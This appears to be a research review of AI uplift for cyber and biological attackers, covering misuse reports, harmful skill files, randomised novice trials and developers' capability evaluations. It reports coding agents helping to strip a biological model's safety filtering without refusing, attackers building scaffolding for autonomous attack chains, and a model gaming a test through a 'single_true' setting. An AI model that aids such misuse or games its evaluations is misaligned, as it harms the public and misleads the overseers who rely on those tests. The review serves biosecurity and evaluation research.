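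Talos's collection covers several companies' models and includes many failures. But everyone in it had left private files exposed by mistake, so careful attackers are probably missing. The researchers chose cases to show the range of their findings, so the cases can't be used to estimate how common each kind of attacker is. Some of the logs may come from legitimate security testers, who write similar instructions and often tell the model that they have permission.

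Talos's finding is also partly circular, because the researchers judged people's skill mostly from the same logs and code that showed how well they did. Someone whose software keeps breaking looks like a novice, so skill and success would appear to go together even if the connection were weak. An independent measure of skill, such as a person's work before AI, would make the conclusion much stronger.

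A larger sample seems at first to favour Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scores each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding ratings of the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Technical skill was part of the score, but its correlation with the rest of the score was only 0.28, so differences in skill accounted for roughly 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in the rest.

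However, the score measures how concerning an account's activity was, and Guru and colleagues point out that it does not predict whether an attack would succeed. A beginner who asks for something very dangerous and fails to use it could still score highly. The weak correlation therefore doesn't contradict Biasini's claim, which is about what attackers achieve.

The selection of accounts may also have weakened the correlation. Anthropic had banned all of them, and Guru and colleagues picked those with enough detail to analyse. An account might attract attention because its user seemed skilled or because the requests were alarming. Unskilled people making minor requests would then be underrepresented, which would make skill and risk look less closely related than they are among attackers generally.

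According to Guru and colleagues, the most dangerous accounts differed from the others in how people organised their agents. One espionage campaign received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used 30 attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors each used. Its operators had built a system in which Claude could carry out one stage after another and decide what to do next. Guru and colleagues expect differences in scaffolding, the code and tools around a model, to matter more as agents improve.

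If they are right, attackers still need skill, but more in setting up agents and less in breaking into computers by hand. Editing skill files, as in the Russian campaign, is an example of this newer skill, which can also spread as files. Anthropic found that several operations used publicly available frameworks for attack agents, or modified versions of them, which gave anyone who downloaded them much of the structure that an earlier state-linked campaign had used.

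AI seems to have reduced the programming and labour an attack requires more than the judgement it requires. Attackers still chose their targets, decided how to make money and reviewed the results, and those who understood their field were better at noticing when an agent had gone wrong. It is less clear how much the playbooks contributed, because neither Anthropic nor Talos compared attackers who used them with similar attackers who used the same models without them.

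### Harmful skill files on public registries

The files in these cases mostly belonged to a single person or group, but people also publish dangerous skill files on public registries such as ClawHub. A harmful skill helps its user harm others, for example by running a scam. A malicious skill attacks the person who installs it, such as a skill advertised as a calendar organizer that secretly copies the user's passwords.

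Security researchers had mostly studied malicious skills. In *HarmfulSkillBench*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues made what they describe as the first large-scale measurement of harmful skills. They collected 98,440 skill files that were public in March 2026, 26,629 from ClawHub and 71,811 from another registry, Skills.Rest. They rated 4,858 (4.93%) as harmful, with a rate of 8.84% on ClawHub and 3.49% on Skills.Rest.

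Jiang and colleagues decided what counts as harmful by combining the usage policies of Anthropic and OpenAI into 21 categories. Fourteen cover uses that the policies prohibit outright, including cyber attacks, fraud, privacy violations and weapons development. The other seven cover sensitive work such as legal, medical and financial advice, which the policies allow if a qualified person reviews the result and the user discloses that AI was involved. A file in these seven categories counted as harmful if it provided for neither safeguard.

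The second group makes the total hard to interpret. It contributed 1,683 files, more than a third of those rated harmful, and without it the harmful share falls to about 3.2%. One of these files calculates intensive care patients' risk of death. Jiang and colleagues describe it as professionally written and based on published medical methods, but it does not require a clinician to check the result. A hospital might have good reason to worry about that, but the file is very different from instructions for fraud.

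Cyber attacks were the largest category, with 1,134 files, followed by privacy violations, fraud, financial advice and abuse of online platforms. Weapons development had 24 files, and violence and hate had five. Some files appear in more than one category.

The researchers used a small language model, GPT-5.4-Mini, to sort the nearly 100,000 files because there were too many for people to read. The model saw each file's name, description and section headings, but not the text beneath them. It scored each file from 0 to 1 in every category three times, and the researchers averaged the three scores. They counted a file as harmful if its average in any category was above 0.60.

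The researchers chose this threshold using 500 files that two people had read and labelled. At this threshold, 74% of the files the model marked as harmful were also harmful in the readers' judgement. If the same proportion held across both registries, about 3,600 of the 4,858 marked files would be harmful. The proportion may differ, because the researchers sampled equal numbers of files from each band of scores, and the registries do not contain equal numbers in each band.

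The method may also have missed harmful files. The model caught 92% of those in the labelled sample, but that sample included only files with a score of at least 0.50, so the readers checked none that the model had rated safer. A file with an innocent description and dangerous instructions underneath could easily have scored lower. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than 4.93%.

The median harmful file on ClawHub had 261 downloads, compared with 229 for the median harmless file. About 2% of the harmful files had no downloads, compared with 13% of the harmless ones. Researchers and automated programs also download files, and a download doesn't show that anyone used the file, let alone to hurt someone.

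Jiang and colleagues also did not test whether the files work. Public skill files vary greatly in quality, and many of the harmful ones may be of little use. But in tests with six models, agents were less likely to refuse a harmful request when a skill file for that kind of task was already loaded.

The study also gives little indication of who wrote the files. A small number of accounts published many of them, and on Skills.Rest the most active tenth of accounts published 48% of the harmful files. The busiest account published 82. An account name does not show whether its owner wrote a file or had an agent produce it, although an agent would make it easier to publish so many.

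*Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (Hu, Shang and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,502 skill files collected from ClawHub up to the same date and found that the site's security labels marked more than 30% as suspicious or malicious. This much higher figure does not contradict the 8.84% in *HarmfulSkillBench*, because the labels mostly concern dangers to the person who installs a file, and a file that helps its user commit fraud may be safe to install.

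The 30% is not a count of attacks either, because files that run code or contact outside services tend to get these labels, and many of the accounts with the most flagged files belong to companies with no bad intentions. The labelling methods also give conflicting results. A language model classified as harmless about 20% of the files that a malware scanner had flagged.

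## Does written or spoken AI help replace hands-on skill in people?

On the evidence so far, AI advice only partly replaces hands-on skill. It has helped beginners a great deal with technical questions on a computer and much less with work at a laboratory bench. Researchers call this help uplift, meaning how much more a person achieves with AI than with the other resources available, usually the internet. The bench trials used models from 2025 or earlier, and participants had a chatbot to consult rather than a finished playbook.

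### The Active Site trial

The research organisation Active Site ran the largest bench trial between June and August 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report on 153 people who worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, but none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques.

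An independent statistician randomly assigned the participants to two groups. The 77 people in one group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The 76 in the other could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group started out much more able than the other. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group each one came from. The models ran without classifiers, which are separate models that block requests in forbidden categories.

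The five tasks together modelled a viral reverse genetics workflow, in which a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it. They were taught only about safety and how to use language models. They had to pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. They could read online forums but could not post on them or message anyone for help.

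Unlike the British laser builders who succeeded, the AI group had no contact with anyone who had done the work before, but they had a source that would answer any question during working hours.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

### What nine finishers can show

To compare the groups, Hong and colleagues divided one success rate by the other, which gives a risk ratio:

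RR = (4 / 77) / (5 / 76) = 0.79

A ratio of 1 would mean AI made no difference. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting a novice's chance of finishing by three quarters or more than doubling it. If one more person with AI had finished and one fewer without it, the AI group would have done better.

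Active Site chose the size of the trial by assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed, many more than actually did. Biology experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

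The forecasters clearly overestimated how many people with AI would finish. They predicted 27%, or about 21 people, but only four finished. They may have been right about the relative benefit, because they expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is inside the confidence interval. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they learned the result and one another's forecasts.

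Other measures in the trial look better for AI. In the cell culture task, which involves keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%. That difference is statistically significant, but leaving out everyone else weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.

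Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who gives up early in a task also misses every later step. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is most likely, but the data are also consistent with no benefit.

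The results without AI are just as relevant to the argument about tacit knowledge. Active Site had expected cell culture to be hard for beginners, because a mentor usually teaches sterile technique and how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. But more than half of the internet group managed it without a mentor or a chatbot. For this task at least, Brent and McKelvey seem right that people overrate the need for a teacher. The low completion rate for the whole sequence suggests that other parts of the work were much harder to learn alone.

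Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey this kind of skill better than text. Between weeks two and eight, people who had AI came to think it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### Untrained hands or bad advice?

Low completion rates could mean that text can't replace manual skill, or that the text was wrong. To find out, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), an analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND.

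They focused on a task that begins with a decision made entirely on a computer, about which materials to combine and how. Sixty people in the AI group had requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. Only 12 completed the task, so a lack of manual skill looked like the main obstacle.

However, many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 people used a wrong combination in their final attempt, and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did. That is 41%, about twice the 21% from the original count.

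According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the models often gave incorrect advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Newer models also handle badly worded questions better. A future trial could therefore find a larger benefit, and Ouagrham-Gormley's point about errors in AI instructions is now weaker.

Her argument about manual skill holds up better. Seventeen of the 29 people who had the right materials and method still did not complete the task. Those 29 may have been more careful or more able than the rest, in which case better advice would not have raised everyone else to the same 41% completion rate. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that they can't tell how many of the others would have failed at the bench anyway.

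Only a new trial could show what novices achieve with 2026 models, and none appears to have come out since the middle of the year. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, published a co-author's account of why such trials are rare. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, during which four new frontier models came out. The co-author considers skilled staff a bigger constraint than money and proposes a trial about every six months. Most of the costs are fixed, so testing several models together adds little to the total.

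### Text, voice and video at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, with more encouraging results for AI. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a particular protein fragment, a common exercise that takes about three days. Five had the internet and ChatGPT o1, an early reasoning model, and five had only the internet.

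| Result | Internet only | Internet and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the work on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed it within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Each group had only five people, so one person's result changes a group's success rate by 20 percentage points. Four of the ten people succeeded on the first attempt. If ChatGPT had made no difference, a random split would still have put at least three of those four in the ChatGPT group about 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so neither group worked entirely from its assigned sources. Romero-Severson and colleagues describe the trial as a pilot and make no claim of statistical significance.

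The trial's observations of how people used the model are more informative than its scores. While designing the trial, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could talk, listen and watch through a camera, expecting beginners to prefer this to reading. Volunteers found it distracting, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. Some disliked the voice or the frequent questions, some had trouble pointing the camera at their work, and most ended up using the written instructions.

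The researchers switched to o1, which seemed to solve the button problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. A playbook might slow people down less, since someone can shorten it before anyone uses it at the bench.

These are early difficulties with one product, and they don't show that spoken help can't work. Developers are already trying to build systems that follow a person's movements. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes LabOS, whose goggles track the wearer's hands with a small camera. If the wearer reaches for the wrong tube, the display shows a warning. This could catch a slip that the wearer hasn't noticed and so wouldn't describe to a chatbot. The developers promise that LabOS can rapidly bring beginners to expert level, a claim best tested with a randomised trial.

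### The gap between answering and doing

The results are much stronger when the whole task takes place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was just over 17% among participants who could use several AI models, compared with about 5% among those who had only the internet.

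The paper's headline is that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio:

OR = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

Here p₀ is accuracy without AI and p₁ is accuracy with it. With AI, the odds of a correct answer rose about fourfold and accuracy rose about 3.5-fold. Both gains are large, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1.

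Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On a set of virology questions, they scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices without AI. The experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

But a correct answer does not show that the novice acquired any skill. About 80% of the participants with AI reported getting direct answers to key questions from it. On many of the tests, the models scored higher alone than novices did using them. On one test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, while novices using AI scored 25.3%. Much of the novices' gain must have come from passing on the models' answers, and they lost some correct answers in the process.

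That works for a question, because the answer is the whole task. At a bench, the person has to carry the answer out, notice when something looks wrong and describe the problem well enough to get help. Long tasks also multiply small weaknesses. Someone with a 75% chance of getting each step right, where one failure ruins the whole attempt, will get through ten steps only about 6% of the time. (Active Site's participants could repeat failed work, so the sum doesn't describe their trial.)

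Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI may be lowering the barrier of expertise and tacit knowledge that has held back biological weapons. Their results support this for expertise that people can use on a computer, but not for manual skill, because none of the tests required it. Zhang and colleagues call transfer to the laboratory an open question.

Writing a plan for an experiment falls somewhere between the two. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan as non-experts with only the internet. That is close to the odds ratio Zhang and colleagues found, and again nobody in the comparison had to carry out the plan.

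AISI also says that in its internal studies, novices with a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no figures and does not say how novices did without AI. The correlation doesn't show that the model caused their success, because people who persist may both ask more questions and succeed more often. Active Site, by contrast, found no clear connection between how much people used AI and whether they succeeded at cell culture.

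Good answers can fail to produce good results even when a task requires no manual skill. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial for AISI in which 157 people attempted simulated cyber attacks, working entirely on computers. The effect of AI on completing a whole attack was mostly too small or uncertain to distinguish from chance, and almost nobody finished the two harder attacks with or without it.

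AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. Active Site's participants likewise started more tasks and got further with AI, but they didn't finish the sequence more often. The cyber trial may understate what AI can do, because half of the people with AI had requests refused, which slowed them down.

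### Are novices the right people to test?

Critics of these trials argue that people with some training matter more than novices. A trained person knows what to ask, can often recognise a wrong answer, and may need help with only one or two steps. Such people should benefit from a new model before novices do, so a government or company that waits for novices to succeed may act too late. There is some historical support for this argument, since Aum Shinrikyo had scientifically trained members and US investigators concluded that a government biodefence researcher had sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

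The usual reply is that there are far more novices. Suppose one person in a million would want to cause mass deaths. There would be 300 such people in a population of 300 million, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with doctorates in biology. With these invented figures, the specialists would be the greater danger only if each were more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice.

This is a high bar, but it may be reachable, because a novice's chance of success could be close to zero. Only nine of Active Site's 153 participants completed the core tasks, even with a fully equipped laboratory, free materials and simplified tasks. The calculation also leaves out everyone between the two extremes, such as people with a first degree in biology. They greatly outnumber people with doctorates, and AI might be enough to fill the gaps in their knowledge.

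The little evidence available does not clearly favour either side. On the easiest attack in the cyber trial, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with a technical background. Aguirre and colleagues treat this as limited evidence that AI narrows skill gaps. In the Active Site trial, prior biology experience made no clear difference to how much AI helped with cell culture, but no participant had enough experience for a good test. No published trial seems to have measured how much AI helps trained people with lab work.

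The METR account calls for pilot studies of expert uplift to begin now, but warns that they will be harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define when the research is new, and work on dangerous subjects needs closer oversight. Experts also differ widely in experience, so two small groups might not be comparable. One solution is to compare how each expert does on one task with AI and a similar task without it. Zhang and colleagues did something like this with ten of their novices, who alternated between working with and without AI.

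Trials with trained people would probably give an earlier warning, and trials with novices would show whether the number of people capable of serious harm is about to grow sharply. We can't infer one group's result from the other's, so Active Site's finding is weak evidence about how much the same models could have helped a graduate student who was stuck on a single step.

### Nobody has tested an agent's playbook on people

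No published trial appears to have given people a playbook that an agent wrote from its own successful runs. Participants in the trials above had to ask the AI for what they needed, and many did not do this well. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a photograph to the model. A playbook would spare readers some of the asking, because the agent would already have chosen what to include, but it would be less flexible than a chatbot if something unexpected happened.

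One of Zhang and colleagues' tests suggests that a novice with the right document may gain little from adding a chatbot, at least for work done on a computer. For a long design problem, every participant received the published paper that described the underlying method. It was the only one of the eight tests on which AI did not help. People with AI scored 53.4% and people without it 58.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues think the paper removed the need to search for the method, which is where AI would have been most useful. However, they had accidentally left out part of the instructions for this test, and some models refused to help, so the comparison is weaker than the others.

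The closest thing to a trial of playbooks comes from teaching. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), a language model put expert tutors' tacit knowledge into written guidelines. Novice tutors recruited online were then randomly assigned different versions of such guidance. Each tutor read the guidance and replied to five students who had made a mistake. The researchers rated the replies for usefulness and care.

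The same design would suit an agent's playbook, but two differences are important. The guidelines described what human experts do, whereas an agent's playbook would describe what had worked for the agent. The tutors also only had to write a reply, so they could apply the advice without learning any physical skill.

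## Do capability evaluations assume that expertise stays scarce?

Many capability evaluations assume that expertise stays scarce. AI developers can't run a trial with volunteers for every new model, so they judge how dangerous a model is mostly by testing the model itself, often comparing its scores with those of human specialists. That comparison is most useful while the specialists' knowledge is hard to get. If an agent can write that knowledge into a file, a model that fails a test might later pass it, unchanged, with the file loaded. Developers' 2026 safety reports address part of this problem, and in biology the need for physical skill limits it.

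### Questions that only insiders can answer

OpenAI built a test called the tacit knowledge and troubleshooting set with the firm Gryphon Scientific. Its 60 multiple-choice questions cover the points in making a biological weapon where missing know-how would hold people up. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company chose tacit knowledge questions that require knowing people in the field or tracking down the researchers who wrote relevant papers, and troubleshooting questions that require having tried the procedure. OpenAI has not published the questions, so models should not have seen them in training.

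In August 2025, OpenAI compared models with two expert baselines. Taking the experts' most common answer to each question gave a score of 80%, while an expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%. Every model tested beat 63%, but none beat 80%. Whether a model scoring 70% looks better or worse than experts therefore depends on the baseline.

A multiple-choice question has to include the right answer among its options, so this set can cover only know-how that somebody has put into words. In Collins's terms, it tests relational tacit knowledge, the kind a playbook records best. The questions are hard because few people have written the answers down, so they could become easier if the answers are written down more widely.

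The Virology Capabilities Test, from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, also covers laboratory troubleshooting. Each question describes a problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. A response earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Even four statements allow 16 combinations, so guessing seldom works. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%. According to Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, the best model in the first published results scored 43.8%, even though the virologists answered questions in their own specialities.

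OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the safety report published with the model, gives results for both tests and for two others on laboratory procedures. The expert mark is the 80th-percentile score, except in the tacit knowledge set, where it is the consensus score.

| Test | Expert mark | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
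| Errors in published procedures (108) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (60) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures (156) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. On the tacit knowledge set, this determines whether the model passes. The gap between its scores with refusals counted as correct and as incorrect is 16 of the 60 questions. If those were the only refusals, the model got 38 of the other 44 right, or 86%, also above the expert mark. The questions it refused may have been harder or easier than the rest.

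OpenAI thinks the tacit knowledge set and the test with unpublished procedures may be saturated, meaning models score too high for the results to be informative, and is considering retiring both. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published at the end of October, lists eight biology tests in its contents and none called tacit knowledge, though the company may have renamed the set. Outside tests show the same trend. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model outscored every human expert on each of the organisation's knowledge tests.

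So this kind of knowledge is no longer scarce for anyone with unrestricted access to a leading model, though refusals and classifiers keep most users from getting it. A playbook could transfer some of it to a weaker model that lacks those safeguards. A weaker model's low score on such a test is therefore only limited reassurance, because someone could supply the missing answers in a file.

The assumption that expertise stays scarce is more plausible where nobody can write a reliable skill file. Agents needed a lot of graded practice to write good skill files for spreadsheets, and that much practice would be slow and expensive in a laboratory.

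OpenAI has also been moving towards questions that no expert can yet answer. It added three tests for GPT-6 Astra in which the model predicts unpublished experimental results. For the next version, according to passages quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), the company collected 21 private results from seven academics and asked the model how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. A file of existing know-how can't contain these answers, although it could contain good methods for predicting them. But the new tests are mostly about original research, so they don't replace the older ones as a check on what a beginner could learn.

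### Thresholds for novices and experts

Developers use test results to decide whether a model has reached a danger threshold, and so which safeguards it needs. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. OpenAI suspects that one of the main obstacles for novices is learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can enable experts to develop a dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without people.

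Anthropic's thresholds have a similar structure. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use known weapons capable of catastrophic harm. It reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to new weapons of this kind.

Both companies already treat their leading models as if they had reached the lower threshold, partly as a precaution. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classifies even the cheapest of three models as High in biology and chemistry. A playbook that helped novices would therefore not change how these companies classify their best models. It could matter more for a model just below the lower threshold, or for deciding whether a model has reached the upper one.

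In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models." In September, it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, partly because the model lacked original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch.

A playbook could help fix some of these weaknesses by listing common errors and realistic values, which an agent could use to check its own estimates. It is less likely to supply original ideas or the judgement to drop a bad plan. Anthropic found that better prompts and software around the model partly corrected the weaknesses, but gaps in ideas and knowledge remained.

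A further difficulty is that CB-2 defines its threshold by what is scarce now. If a specialist's methods became available as a file, a team might succeed with the model and the file where the model alone would not have been enough. The danger would have increased, but a test of the model by itself would give the same result as before.

Anthropic has some evidence on how much specialist knowledge still matters. It gave five PhD-level biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, 16 hours to plan the defence of a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

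Five teams are too few for a firm conclusion, and even the generalists had doctorates in biology. The specialists also noticed a trade-off that the model had missed. The exercise suggests that a trained biologist with a model can do much of the planning of a specialist in a neighbouring field, but it doesn't show that a novice could.

For the next model, Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these figures and agrees that the model does not reach CB-2, but asks what higher number would have changed the decision. The question is reasonable, since a threshold without a number leaves a lot to the judgement of the company that wants to release the model.

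The estimate also depends on the resources available to people without the model, which could come to include playbooks from public sites. Suppose, hypothetically, that 5% of people succeed at a task using only the internet and 20% succeed when they also have AI. If playbooks then spread and the rates rise to 15% and 30%, uplift falls from fourfold to twofold, even though more people in both groups succeed. A trial that reports only the ratio would make the situation look safer, so developers should publish the success rates too.

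### When coding agents blur the line

Biosecurity researchers used to think that novices and experts would benefit from different kinds of AI. Language models would "raise the floor" by giving novices access to knowledge. Specialised biological models, which predict or design things like proteins and genomes, would "raise the ceiling" by letting experts design more dangerous pathogens.

*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a paper by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black published by the research organisation GovAI, argues that this division no longer works well. An agent can operate a specialised model for someone who could not have used it before, and let an expert try far more designs. It might also help people remove a specialised model's safeguards or build a new model for a harmful purpose.

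They tried a small version of this themselves. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used a coding agent to retrain an openly available biological model on data its developers had left out for safety. Experts had already shown that such retraining could partly undo the safeguard. Lukosiute finished in a weekend, and the agent never refused. Righetti and colleagues think the result adds little risk at present because better public models exist.

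The experiment provides limited evidence about complete novices. Lukosiute already knew how to train AI models, which was the harder technical part. She also had training code that other scientists had published after an earlier expert spent several weeks on similar work. The improvement was not statistically significant on data held back from the retraining (P = 0.10). Righetti and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say that a more precise claim would need a study with a control group.

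The published code matters because it was itself codified know-how. The agent and the code each saved some of the time, and a single case can't show how much each contributed. An evaluator who had tested the agent without that code might have concluded that the agent couldn't do the task.

According to Righetti and colleagues, most leading developers test whether their models give out dangerous information or help people operate biological tools, but do not seem to test systematically whether the models help people alter or build them. They want developers to test for this privately. They also point out that high-quality data may be a greater obstacle than programming. The measurements behind one well-known protein model took decades and cost about $12 billion. A playbook can explain how to use such data but can't create it, so in some areas of biology the main barrier could remain even if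 everyone had an expert's methods.

### Starting every attempt from scratch

Most published tests give the agent a task and tools but no notes from earlier attempts. People don't usually work that way. In the GovAI experiment, the first session found and removed a faulty entry in the data, but the computer then ran out of disk space and had to restart. The new session had no record of the first. It processed the data again and left the faulty entry in, and Lukosiute did not notice. She also told the agent to write notes that later sessions could read.

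Running a test many times does not solve the problem if each attempt is independent. In its August 2025 cyber tests, OpenAI reported a score called pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. If each attempt has probability p, this is

1 − (1 − p)¹²

An agent that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 independent attempts (its pass@12). This is useful to know because an attacker may need only one success. But after one success, an agent could write down what worked and might then succeed far more than 5% of the time on similar tasks. Independent attempts can't measure this improvement.

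OpenAI tested whether a written plan helped by running agents on five simulated computer networks. Some runs gave the agents only a goal and access, and others added a rough plan for reaching the goal. No model solved any of the five networks, with or without the plan. Those models apparently could not carry out the individual steps, so a better plan made no visible difference. That result is now out of date, because in September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Both GPT-6.2 models have the same rating, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

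Anthropic, working with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, ran a closer test of accumulated notes. It gave models measurements of RNA sequences and asked them to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. In the standard version, each model started from scratch. In another, it also received eight reports in which an older Claude model described its own attempts at the task, with their scores, and instructions to improve on them.

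Previous models did better in the second version on every measure except the accuracy of predictions across all the sequences, where the difference was tiny or negative. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. But the models with reports also had 24 hours of computing time instead of two, and two million tokens instead of one million, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the reports from the benefit of the extra time and tokens.

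It also can't show whether the models would have beaten people who had the same reports. Dyno has given the standard task to 57 skilled people since 2018, and Anthropic notes that none of them saw earlier attempts. An expert baseline usually reflects people working without such help, so giving notes only to the model makes the comparison unfair. In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR knew of no automated test for CB-2 newer than this one, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026.

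Starting from scratch also has advantages, because it makes scores easier to compare and stops an agent from learning about the test instead of the subject. OpenAI recently retired a test in which models had to pick out working proteins from groups of five without knowing how many worked. Some unfinished versions of its model figured out that only one did, because a setting in the test software had "single_true" in its name. An agent that kept notes could record this, which would raise its score the next time, but the note would be useless in a real laboratory.

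A fair test that lets an agent use notes needs one set of tasks for practice and another for the final score. The second set should be different enough that the agent can't reuse its practice answers, but similar enough that a good procedure still applies.

### How one hard step limits the whole

How much better notes matter also depends on whether they help with every part of a project. The following calculation is only an illustration. Suppose a project has ten independent steps, all of which must succeed. The chance of completing it is the product of the chances for each step:

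P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₀

If each step of a ten-step project succeeds 80% of the time, the whole project succeeds about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If a playbook raises every step to 95%, the project succeeds about 60% of the time. But if one step has a 10% success rate that text can't improve, the project succeeds only about 6% of the time, even with the other nine at 95% (0.95⁹ × 0.1).

The ten steps in the last case have a higher average success rate than those in the first (86.5% versus 80%), but the project as a whole is less likely to succeed. Evaluators who want to know whether the scarcity of expertise still protects anyone need to find the hardest step and measure it separately, because an average score would hide its effect.

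However, the playbook can still do harm despite the hard step. With nine steps at 80% and one at 10%, the project would succeed about 1.3% of the time. Raising the other nine to 95% increases this to 6.3%, nearly five times as much. The hard step keeps the total below 10% however good the playbook is, but it does not reduce the relative gain. Someone who could hire a skilled person for that one step would also remove most of the protection it provides.

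In real projects, however, people can often repeat a failed step, and someone who is good at one step is likely to be good at related ones. In laboratory work, the step that text can't improve may be physical handling, as the human trials suggest. Brent and McKelvey would expect fewer such steps than Ouagrham-Gormley would. An agent carrying out an attack entirely on a computer may face no such step, although it may still lack access or good judgement.

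### Better tests and their costs

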